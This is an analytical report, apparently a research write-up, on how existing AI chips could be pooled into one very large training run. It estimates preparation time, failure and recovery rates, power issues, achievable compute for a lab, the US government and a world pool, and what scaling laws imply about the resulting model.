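More chips can't shorten a long attempt much, because the model has to write it one step at a time. Most attempts are short, but some coding attempts take hours. If an attempt takes three hours and at most eight versions of the model may contribute to it, updates have to be at least 22 minutes apart. That allows about 6,400 updates in 100 days, compared with 3 million in the pretraining example. The project could discard the slowest attempts, but then the model would learn less from the longest tasks.

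More compute also brings diminishing returns. Khatri and colleagues found that the pass rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

**pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)**

*C* is the compute used, *R₀* the starting pass rate, *A* the ceiling and *C_mid* the compute needed for half the possible gain. *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. They fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run and correctly predicted that the model would level off at a pass rate of about 0.65. With their value of *B*, 1.7, ten times more compute near the ceiling closes 98% of the remaining gap.

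Allowing longer attempts and using larger batches both raised this ceiling, though, and a larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the compute. A consolidated project would therefore gain more from using a larger model and new tasks than from repeating the same ones. These experiments were also tiny compared with such a project, since a million H100e have enough raw capacity to supply the compute of that longest run every 15 minutes. INTELLECT-3 was still improving when its training ended.

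Gains from reinforcement learning in one subject don't always carry over to others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics. Both got better at it, but in other subjects one model's score often rose while the other's fell. On many tasks, the trained models succeeded more often on the first try but solved fewer problems when given 1,024 tries at each. They also found that how well early results predict later ones depends on the training tasks and the subject tested.

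### Whether rollouts count as part of the run

A narrow count of the chips in a training run includes only those that compute gradients. The argument for leaving out rollout workers is that they do ordinary inference, can join or leave during the run, and don't have to synchronize with one another. Counting them could make a loose collection of data centers look like one machine.

A broad count of the run's compute also includes rollouts and grading. The trainer needs new attempts for its next update, and the workers that generate them need the trainer's new weights, so the two form one loop. That fits the definition of a run as one continuous, coordinated computation that produces one model. Some methods also have no clear boundary between the stages. For example, *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) mixes fixed data with newly generated responses, in proportions that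 can change throughout training.

Synthetic data is harder to classify. If the current model generates it during training, it is much like a rollout. But data generated months earlier could be used to train several models, and adding all the compute used to generate it to each model's total would count that compute more than once.

Suppose 200,000 H100s train a model for 100 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak, while 800,000 more generate attempts at 5% of their 8-bit peak. The narrow count gives 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the broad count about 1.4 × 10²⁷. The broad count includes five times as many chips as the narrow one but only about twice as much arithmetic, because the chips generating attempts spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

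Whether inference chips count as part of a training run made little difference for early reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. It would matter a great deal for a consolidated run, because if those chips count, a project could truthfully announce a million-chip training run even though only 200,000 of the chips had a network good enough for pretraining.

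## Preparing the run and keeping it going through failures

After choosing the chips that will pretrain the model, a project has to get them working together and keep them working for the whole run. Nobody has published a timetable for doing this with other owners' chips. The times below are rough guesses for several hundred thousand H100e at two or three sites.

| Step | Time | What it has to wait for |
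|---|---|---|
| Inventory and security checks | 1 to 2 weeks | Access to the sites |
| Removing existing work | Days for experiments, up to 3 months for live services | The owner's consent or a legal order |
| Network tests, and rewiring if needed | 1 to 2 weeks in a hall built for training, 1 to 3 months in others | An empty hall |
| Porting the software | None if the code already runs on these chips, otherwise 2 to 3 months | A small test cluster |
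| Copying the data | Days | Storage at each site |
| Small trial runs | 2 to 4 weeks | A few thousand chips |
| Growing to full size in stages | 3 to 8 weeks | All of the above |

Engineers can port the code, copy the training text and do small trial runs while the owner is still clearing the main halls. Copying the text is quick, since 180 trillion tokens at four bytes each would cross a 100-gigabit link in 16 hours. But rewiring can't start until a hall is empty, and nobody can test the full system until every hall is ready. The whole job might take 5 to 12 weeks at sites built for training, and 3 to 8 months if the halls need rewiring.

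The best evidence on clearing data centers comes from Meta, which emptied five that were in production to build its cluster of 129,000 H100s "in a matter of months" (Meta (2025)). According to Oladimeji (2025), it had to move thousands of racks without causing outages noticeable to users. A government willing to accept outages could go faster, but Meta had the advantage of owning everything involved.

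A project can test some of its software before it has any of the chips. Salpekar and colleagues simulated a 100,000-GPU run on ordinary processors and found that agreeing on which groups of chips were healthy took 9 seconds. They cut this to 0.7 seconds, and the real cluster later gave the same result.

Long preparation removes much of the reason to use existing chips. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps tripling each year, it grows by about 70% in six months. Epoch AI estimates that a training run longer than about nine months isn't worthwhile, because a run that started later could use better chips and algorithms. Epoch also thinks developers can add chips in the middle of a run, so a project could start the real run in the first data hall that is ready while engineers prepare the others.

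### What small trials miss

Some faults appear only at scale. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes a Korean project that trained a 102-billion-parameter model on 60 servers with eight Blackwell GPUs each. A storage bottleneck appeared at 60 servers that tests on two to four had not revealed. Training speed, apparently measured per GPU, was 22% lower on 60 servers than on 16 until engineers changed how they divided the model. Another fault made the job take over eight hours to start. A larger project would do better to grow in steps, perhaps from 1,000 chips to 10,000 and then 50,000, comparing the loss and utilization with predictions at each size.

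Even an experienced lab can need a long time to prepare a run. OpenAI began preparing for GPT-4.5 about a year before the run and carried out several very large trial runs, but still launched with unresolved problems. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, records that failure rates were high early on and dropped significantly later. Training was also slow at first. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a staff member recalling that the estimated time to completion shifted from "let's say, two years to something tangible" as the team fixed problems.

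One of those problems was a crash that happened only once every hundred or thousand updates. It came from a fault in a rarely used piece of PyTorch's code for adding up numbers, an explanation that had come last in a staff vote on the cause. Fixing the fault also removed several others that had seemed unrelated. Berg and Ho cite GPT-4.5 as a reason to doubt that a national project could grow very quickly, since trial runs take time however many chips are available.

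### How often a large run would fail

Meta's Llama 3 run in 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, according to *MoFa* (2025). That is one every three hours, or one per chip every 5.8 years. At the same rate per chip, a run on a million chips would be interrupted about every three minutes.

| Evidence | Years between failures, per chip | Time between failures on a million chips |
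|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | 5.8 | 3 minutes |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | 9.5 | 5 minutes |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | 3.4 | 1.8 minutes |
| Lablup's report, 504 Blackwells | 4.5 | 2.3 minutes |

Salpekar and colleagues report the two later Meta figures, which are inconsistent. The failure rate on 32,000 GPUs implies a failure every 50 minutes on 100,000, but they expect one every 18 minutes. The Blackwell figure is based on only 17 failures.

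Engineers normally protect a run by saving *checkpoints*, which are complete copies of its state. After a failure, every chip goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Frequent saving takes time, but rare saving means more repeated work. The best compromise is roughly

**time between saves = √(2 × save time × time between failures)**

and the share of time lost to saving and repeated work is then about √(2 × save time ÷ time between failures).

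The trillion-parameter model's parameters take up two terabytes and the Adam optimizer's records take up about six times as much, so a checkpoint is about 14 terabytes. Saving one takes 56 seconds at 250 GB/s, the maximum speed of the storage in Lablup's report. With a failure every three hours, the run should save every 19 minutes and would lose about 10% of its time. With a failure every three minutes, it should save every 2.4 minutes and would lose 78%. At the storage's measured average speed, only 16% of the maximum, a save would take almost six minutes, so if failures came every three minutes, most saves would fail before they finished.

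Faster storage and saving in the background would help, but restarting is a bigger problem. Salpekar and colleagues found that a full restart took up to ten minutes on about 100,000 GPUs. Reconnecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, but reconnecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds, and the first update after a restart could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which less specialized software took 1,000 seconds to connect just 2,048 GPUs. If failures came at random every three minutes on average, only about one in 27 ten-minute restarts would finish before the next failure.

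### Recovering without stopping everything

Copying the training state to the memory of other servers is much faster than saving it to storage. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this at every update and slows training by less than 0.9%. The system also keeps tested spare servers running, which made recovery up to 11 times as fast in tests. A three-month job using the system on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on useful training. But at Llama 3's failure rate, a job of that size would fail only about every five hours, and a larger run would fail more often.

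*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a test on 64 GPUs in which recovery took 88 seconds, even with copies in memory and prepared spares. On a million chips, with a failure every three minutes, recoveries that long would take up nearly half the time. The paper's own system keeps the model in GPU memory when the training program crashes and has a second program ready to take over on the same chips. It recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpoint systems tested. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs with a crash every ten minutes, it kept useful training time above 95%. However, it works only if the hardware is still usable. Restarting on the same machines fixed 23% of failures in one set of ByteDance jobs and 73% in a study on 256 GPUs.

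If a chip does break, the run can continue without the group of chips it belongs to. That group restarts, then copies the latest state from a healthy group. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 98,000 H100s in 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. They estimate that it raises useful training time from 44% to 80%, assuming a failure every 18 minutes and a three-minute stall for each. The stalls in the test added up to nearly five minutes per failure, which would give about 72%, but fixing two faults that the test revealed should bring the stalls down to about three minutes. Smaller tests on 256 GPUs found no lasting harm to the model from dropping groups and adding them back.

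On a million chips, a three-minute stall for every failure would still leave almost no time for training. The groups would have to stop waiting for one another, as in the low-communication methods for distant sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* includes a simulation of the share of chip time that goes into useful work:

| Chips | One group that restarts fully | One group that drops failed parts | 8 independent groups | 16 independent groups |
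|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

The simulation assumes one failure per chip per year, about six times the rate in Llama 3's training. But it also assumes that a group can reorganize in tens of seconds, whereas Meta's restarts took minutes. A consolidated run would probably need both independent groups and fast recovery within each one.

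### Silent errors and slow machines

Some faulty chips give wrong answers without reporting an error. When a wrong answer corrupts a gradient, the all-reduce spreads the bad gradient to every copy of the model. Meta blamed such errors for six of Llama 3's interruptions, and Google estimated one every week or two while training Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). At Llama 3's rate, a million chips would have one such interruption about every three and a half hours.

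Chips that have served users without trouble may still have this fault, because the heavy load of training can expose defects that ordinary tests miss. In the 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from silent or other numerical errors to just seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. Their best test runs the same short training job twice on one server, with all randomness removed, and checks that the results match exactly. A project could test every server this way before the run.

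Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) deliberately introduced errors into small training runs in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. Some errors caused sudden jumps in the loss, and others made lasting changes to the model. Repeating the last update whenever a detector flagged a possible error largely prevented the harm, though their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters.

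Slow machines, or *stragglers*, are harder to notice than broken ones. Lablup cites a study in which stragglers affected 59% of large jobs and delayed them by 35% on average. In Lablup's own cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times that operators took a server out of use. Removing the worst machines early is therefore one of the easiest ways to speed up a run, but it requires records that a new operator might not have. Network congestion can also slow a run, for 72 minutes on average in measurements cited by *MCCL* (2026).

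### Power swings

Power use in a synchronized run swings widely and quickly. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power use can drop by 80% within milliseconds when it pauses to exchange data. For 100,000 H100s, *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing at 67 MW. If updates take one to ten seconds, the swings can match the frequency at which distant parts of a large power grid naturally oscillate against each other, and could make those oscillations worse. The trillion-parameter example, with an update every 2.4 seconds, is in this range. Fast swings can also overload local transformers and wear out turbine shafts, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026).

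An inference hall has probably never produced swings like these. The project would need to warn the utility and smooth the load. EasyRider, a power supply for each rack, spreads a sudden drop over tens of seconds, but installing it would add work in every hall. Filling the pauses with extra computation, as Microsoft does, needs no new hardware but wastes some electricity. Meta's smoothing system also added 45 seconds to each stall in the 98,000-GPU test.

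The data center may not have enough power for every chip to train at full speed. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as a data center's most power-hungry work. Meta got the most total computing from its power supply by planning to limit each chip to about 80% of its maximum power. When a power panel nears its limit, Meta slows all the chips on it equally, since one slow chip would delay the rest anyway.

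### Security and staff when the owner is unwilling

*Firmware* is the low-level software inside chips, network cards and the controllers that operators use to manage servers remotely. Someone who controls it can shut down or tamper with a machine regardless of the operating system's restrictions. The project would need the owner's administrator keys to check the firmware against the makers' signed versions. Without those keys, technicians might have to reset each server by hand. At half an hour per server, 100 technicians would need about eight working days to reset the 12,500 servers that hold 100,000 H100s.

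A hostile operator could still loosen a cable or return a faulty server to the pool, and such sabotage would be hard to recognize in a run that already has a failure every few minutes. Even without sabotage, staff might do only what the law requires and not mention which machines are unreliable. In the Korean project, five organizations that all wanted the run to succeed had to share their monitoring data to find the storage bottleneck.

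Each additional site also gives thieves another place to steal the model, because every site that trains separately holds a complete copy. The trillion-parameter model's weights would fit on a portable drive. Encrypting the drives and the fiber links would help but wouldn't stop someone who controls a running server. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a mode that encrypts data in use and lets the user verify the firmware, though engineers would have to test how much it slows a large run. Rollout workers also need the current weights, so the least trusted sites are better suited to generating synthetic data with openly available models.

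Staff may be scarcer than chips. GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, according to the Deciphr AI notes, and a US rated order can't stop engineers from resigning. Automatic restarts help a little. In Lablup's report, their median downtime was 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for manual restarts, but only four of the 12 series of automatic retries got the job running again.

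### Signs that a run is failing

Someone with access to the run's records could look for:

- a loss that jumps repeatedly, stays above the curve predicted from trial runs, or becomes "not a number"
- falling utilization, or a shrinking number of working chips
- repeated returns to the same checkpoint
- long periods with no new log entries (standard software can take 30 to 60 minutes to report that a job has frozen)
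- an estimated finish date that keeps moving later.

Outsiders have less evidence of how the run is going. Repeated drops in a site's power use, each lasting minutes, suggest restarts, but the drops may not show if the operator smooths the load. If the project starts returning chips to their owners early, it has probably given up on the planned size. A single bad sign is weak evidence of trouble, since OpenAI's staff said that about half of the things that worried them while training GPT-4.5 turned out to be fine.

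## How large a run could result

All the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 could have performed about 5.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days if every one of them had joined the same run. A real project would lose part of that ceiling at each step:

**run size = ceiling × share obtained × share fit × utilization retained × time left**

*Share obtained* is the fraction of chips in the pool that stop other work for the project. *Share fit* is the fraction of those chips that can join pretraining, given their networks, links and software. *Utilization retained* is the fraction of the usual 40% utilization that remains after losses from failures, mixed chips and slow links. *Time left* is the fraction of the 100 days following the decision that remains after preparation.

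### Values for three cases

The table gives low, middle and high values for a leading lab (OpenAI), the US government, and an imagined pool of all the world's chips.

| Factor | Leading lab | US government | World pool | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating chips (H100e) | 1.74 million | 11.5 million | 16 million | Modeled |
| Ceiling for 100 days (FLOP) | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.9 × 10²⁸ | 5.5 × 10²⁸ | Modeled, assuming 40% utilization |
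| Share obtained | 0.5 / 0.75 / 0.95 | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.75 | 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.9 | Judged |
| Share fit | 0.4 / 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.35 / 0.6 | 0.15 / 0.25 / 0.5 | Modeled for large sites, judged for the rest |
| Utilization retained | 0.6 / 0.8 / 0.95 | 0.4 / 0.7 / 0.9 | 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.85 | Measured up to about 100,000 chips, judged beyond |
| Time left | 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.5 | Judged |

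In the low case for the share of compute obtained, the lab stops only its research and development, which uses about half of its computing. In the middle case it also stops half of its inference, and in the high case it stops nearly all of it. The government's middle value is 60%, the share of a cloud company's chips ordered in the worked legal example, and its high value is roughly everything that rated orders can reach. The values for a world pool are guesses because no such pool exists.

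The government's low value is close to a guess from a forum debate in 2023. One participant estimated that all the world's AI hardware, at 10²² FLOP/s, could perform 10²⁹ FLOP in about four months. Another replied that nobody, including the US government, could gather more than about 30% of the existing hardware, and that anyone who did would scale up gradually rather than risk everything on one run. The second participant also pointed out that the 10²² figure was based on an H100 performing 4,000 trillion operations a second, about four times its real 16-bit speed.

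The 30% figure was given without a calculation. At the end of 2025, 30% of the world's AI compute would have been 4.8 million H100e, or 42% of the chips in the United States. The figure looks too low as a legal limit, since Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's compute. It is more plausible as a guess about how much a government would manage to consolidate in practice.

**Share fit.** Large sites are the best candidates for pretraining, and Epoch AI's data on individual data centers give a rough count of them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using four sites with at least 150,000 H100e each:

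- Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, with 370,000
- Stargate Abilene, with 250,000
- Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, with 210,000
- Microsoft's Project Osmium, with 150,000.

The four sites add up to 980,000 H100e, or 56% of OpenAI's fleet. But Microsoft also uses Atlanta and Goodyear. If it had half of each, OpenAI would be left with 690,000. With the lab's low, middle and high values, the main run would have about 350,000, 650,000 and 990,000 H100e. These correspond roughly to Atlanta alone, OpenAI's share of the four sites, and all four in full.

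The same data show eight US sites with at least 200,000 H100e each at the end of 2025. Together they had 2.3 million H100e, or 20% of the country's operating compute. The government's middle case uses about that many. Its high case uses 5.2 million, so it also needs many smaller sites, some of which would probably need rewiring. The data show no site outside the United States with 200,000 H100e then, so the estimate for the world pool uses a lower share.

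**Utilization retained.** Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs supports an estimate that a run would retain roughly 0.7 to 0.8 of its utilization after failures. Larger runs would have more failures, more sites and more kinds of chip. These values leave out the extra data that low-communication training may need, because needing more data makes each operation less useful without reducing how many are performed.

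A lab might lose only three to ten weeks of the time available for the run, because it already knows its own chips and software. The government would lose six to thirteen weeks, including the time companies take to respond to its orders.

### The results

The chips that can't pretrain can generate rollouts. At 5% of its 8-bit peak speed, each does about a quarter as much arithmetic as a pretraining chip running at 40% of its 16-bit peak. The broad count in the table assumes all the remaining chips generate rollouts for as many days as pretraining lasts, for example by running partly trained versions of the model.

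The last two columns show results without the deadline, with the run lasting a full 100 days after preparation. All results are in units of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Case | H100e in the main run | Pretraining, 100-day deadline | With rollouts | Pretraining, full 100 days | With rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, low | 0.35 million | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Lab, middle | 0.65 million | **1.1** | 1.4 | **1.8** | 2.3 |
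| Lab, high | 0.99 million | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Government, low | 0.92 million | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Government, middle | 2.4 million | **1.7** | 2.9 | **5.8** | 9.6 |
| Government, high | 5.2 million | 9.6 | 11 | 16 | 19 |
| World, low | 1.2 million | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| World, middle | 2.8 million | **1.1** | 2.6 | **5.7** | 13 |
| World, high | 7.2 million | 10 | 14 | 21 | 27 |

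With a 100-day deadline, the three middle results are almost the same. The government has more than six times as many chips available as the lab, but it obtains a smaller share of them, can connect fewer of the ones it gets, and spends 70 of the 100 days preparing. If the government can wait about 170 days for the finished run, it gets about three times as much pretraining compute as the lab. Pooling the rest of the world's chips adds nothing to the middle result, although a slightly higher guess for the share of chips fit for the run would change that.

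The low and high results exaggerate the uncertainty because they assume that every factor goes badly or every factor goes well. If the errors are independent, the government's range for a full 100 days narrows from 1.3–16 to about **2.4–11 × 10²⁷ FLOP**. The errors are probably not fully independent, since a well-run project would tend to do better at every step.

*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) provides an outside check on the scale. It estimates that Fairwater Atlanta could do around 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in 90 to 100 days, or about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total. The formula here gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the same site at full utilization, before any loss to failures or preparation.

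Training for nine months, about the longest that Epoch AI thinks worthwhile, would multiply the full-length results by 2.7. Longer training already accounts for about a third of the growth in run size since 2018, according to Epoch AI.

### Adjusting for late 2026

The stock of AI compute has grown since the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a 2.6-fold increase in compute capacity over a year. OpenAI's compute has probably grown faster. Outside forecasts put its data center capacity at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI takes to mean about four times as much compute.

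If the other factors stay the same, the middle results for a full 100 days of pretraining become about **7 × 10²⁷ FLOP** for the lab and **1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP** for the government. The share of compute suitable for the run may also have increased. Epoch AI projects that at least 18 American sites now have 200,000 H100e or more each, about 8 million in total.

### Comparison with the largest known runs

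Labs seldom publish how much compute they use, so the comparison depends on outside estimates. In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a newer *New York Times* figure of nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Many leading models need much less compute, including the 2026 Claude models that stayed under 10²⁶ FLOPs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. In the backslashN thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's larger Fable 5.0 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, and that a pretraining run the company has delayed to January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷.

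With late-2026 chips, the lab's middle result is about seven times the GPT-6 Astra figure, and the government's is about 15 times. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would take 14 or 15 months, and a fifteenfold increase about 20 months. The project would spend about five or six of those months preparing and training.

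Most of the middle results are also below 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the point at which data movement starts to reduce utilization for a three-month run on H100s. But that limit is proportional to the square of the duration, so it falls to about 2.2 × 10²⁷ with only 30 days left for training. The government's middle run under the 100-day deadline would use 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the chips of 2025 and 4.5 × 10²⁷ with those of 2026. By the cube-root rule, the larger run would lose about a fifth of its utilization if all its chips were H100s, though Blackwells with faster links would lose less.

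### Epoch AI's estimate for a national project

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated in two ways that an American project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. Their headline figure is more than ten times the government's middle result. It assumes that the project makes large new chip purchases as well as using existing chips, and that money and political support are no obstacle.

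Berg and Ho estimate that a project funded at the Apollo program's peak rate could carry out a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At its peak, Apollo cost about 0.8% of US GDP, equivalent to $244 billion a year in today's economy. They assume three years of spending at that level, with 80% going to hardware. An H100 provides 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic, and they expect this to improve by 30% a year. A 100-day run at 40% utilization would then total 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which they double for 8-bit arithmetic.

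One estimate based on Nvidia's sales puts the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and projects that the country will add about $230 billion a year. The total converts to 27 million H100 equivalents, which by this estimate could perform around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

The conversion from chips to FLOP in the sales method is wrong, or relies on an assumption that they don't mention. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, the calculation is:

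27 million × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ **9 × 10²⁸ FLOP**

Even at 100% utilization, the chips would perform only 2.3 × 10²⁹ operations in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, they would perform 1.8 × 10²⁹ at 40% utilization and would need 65% to reach 3 × 10²⁹. The headline figure is therefore about right for an 8-bit run, but roughly double what the same chips could do at 16 bits. If GPT-4 was trained at 16 bits, the headline figure also overstates the increase over GPT-4, which is about 4,400-fold on a 16-bit basis instead of 10,000-fold.

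A larger problem is that the power estimate looks too low. Berg and Ho say that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, or about 270 watts each, including cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* later found that a stock of just over 15 million H100e would draw more than 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and buildings. At that rate, 27 million would need about 18 gigawatts for the chips alone.

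Newer chips use less power for the same speed, but that can't explain the whole gap. Berg and Ho start from 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s, add 10% for cooling and other overheads, and assume that efficiency improves by 40% a year. They also list "utilization of 0.4" among their power assumptions. Their total makes sense only if they multiplied the power by 0.4, which would assume that a chip doing 40% of its peak arithmetic uses 40% of its peak power. Chips used for training draw far more than 40%. Without this factor, their method gives about 18.5 gigawatts.

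The correction weakens their argument that one place could power the whole run. They cite 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, which would cover 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of 18.5. The correction matters less for consolidating existing compute, because installed chips already have power where they are.

New purchases account for most of the projected increase. Hardware already in the country made up about an eighth of the combined cost of existing and new hardware, and a smaller share of the computing power, since older chips do less per dollar. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would produce a four- to fivefold gain and bring progress forward by about a year, which is consistent with the largest runs growing four- to fivefold a year. The rest of their projected 500-fold increase over Grok 3, a factor of at least 100, would therefore come from new chips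 and from using a larger share of them in one run.

Berg and Ho's forecast of the chip supply now looks too low. If US capacity has grown as fast as the world's, the US already has about 30 million H100e in operation, a year earlier than they forecast and without a national project. They also warn that their estimate omits the difficulty of obtaining the chips, the effect of extra demand on prices, and the time needed for trial runs. With the government's middle discounts, their 27 million H100e would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a full 100 days of 16-bit pretraining, or 7% of the headline figure.

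## What the extra compute would buy and what it would displace

A run of 10²⁸ FLOP on the chips of late 2026 falls between the middle results for a leading lab and for the US government. Researchers can roughly estimate how good the resulting model would be using *scaling laws*, which are formulas fitted to many smaller runs.

### From compute to loss

At about six operations per parameter per token, a dense model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens takes

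**C = 6ND**

The same compute can train a big model on little data or a small model on a lot. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the balance used in the earlier example of 10²⁸ FLOP:

1. C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²
2. N = √(10²⁸ ÷ 120) ≈ 9.1 × 10¹², or about **9 trillion parameters**
3. D = 20N ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁴, or about **180 trillion tokens**.

The best-known formula for the loss itself comes from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla work in 2022:

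**L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28**

The first number is a floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the error added by using a finite model and finite data, and only these shrink with scale.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.3 trillion | 26 trillion | 0.103 |
| 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.1 trillion | 82 trillion | 0.073 |
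| 10²⁸ FLOP | 9.1 trillion | 180 trillion | 0.058 |

Going from the second row to the third takes 5 times the compute and removes about a fifth of the remaining loss, but lowers the total loss by less than 1%. Going from the first row to the third takes 50 times the compute, removes 44% of the remaining loss, and lowers the total by 2.5%. The exact values are unreliable, though the diminishing returns are much better established. DeepMind fitted the formula to runs many thousands of times smaller than these, and models have changed a lot since.

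### Whether there is enough text

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so 180 trillion would be five times as much. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text, or about 650 trillion tokens, and would grow by half by 2030. Much of that text is spam, boilerplate and near-copies. If a developer's filters kept a tenth of it, 65 trillion tokens would remain, and the model would have to train on them almost three times to reach 180 trillion.

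In published experiments on models of up to 9 billion parameters, the first four passes over a text were nearly as useful as new text, but further passes soon became much less useful. With four passes, the run would need 45 trillion unique tokens, not much more than Qwen3 used. Epoch AI estimates that the usable supply in 2030 will be 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, allowing for repetition and including images, audio and video. Even the low end is more than twice the 180 trillion tokens this run would process in total.

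A sparse model needs more data than a dense one for the same compute. Vladimir Nesov, in the backslashN thread, guesses that 60 tokens per active parameter is about right for one common degree of sparsity. At that ratio, 10²⁸ FLOP would train 5.3 trillion active parameters on about 320 trillion tokens, or 80 trillion unique tokens used four times each. This would leave less of the available data to spare.

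Synthetic data could more than fill the gap, since a million H100e could generate 24 times the 180 trillion tokens in 100 days. But a model's own writing mostly recombines what it has already learned. It probably adds most where something other than the model can check the result, for example by running a program or verifying a proof by computer. A run that depended heavily on synthetic data might therefore improve a model's programming and mathematics more than its other abilities.

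### Years of ordinary progress

Another way to value a jump is to ask how long the usual growth would have taken to produce it:

**years = log(jump) ÷ log(yearly growth)**

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and it later raised the estimate to about fivefold. It also estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, with a range of two to six. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumors of tenfold gains.

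| Usual growth per year | 5-fold jump | 50-fold jump |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone, 4-fold | 14 months | 34 months |
| Compute alone, 5-fold | 12 months | 29 months |
| Compute and methods, 15-fold (5 × 3) | 7 months | 17 months |
| Compute and methods, 50-fold (5 × 10) | 5 months | 12 months |

The lower rows better indicate how far ahead the new model would be, because competitors benefit from better methods as well as more chips. If the project needs half a year, ordinary growth would more than double compute in that time even without it, so a 5-fold jump would leave the project less than four months ahead at the 15-fold rate.

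### Why lower loss doesn't translate directly into ability

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) makes a serious case that loss is what matters, arguing that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and published the loss figures for the company's models along with the argument.

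Some of those figures fit the argument poorly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had only slightly lower loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Yet Epoch AI finds that the best score on its AI capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

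In 2026 the mismatch reversed, and progress on pretraining loss sped up more than progress in ability. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Measures of ability did not speed up to match, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Part of the pattern could be a measurement artifact, since the test data were few and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens.

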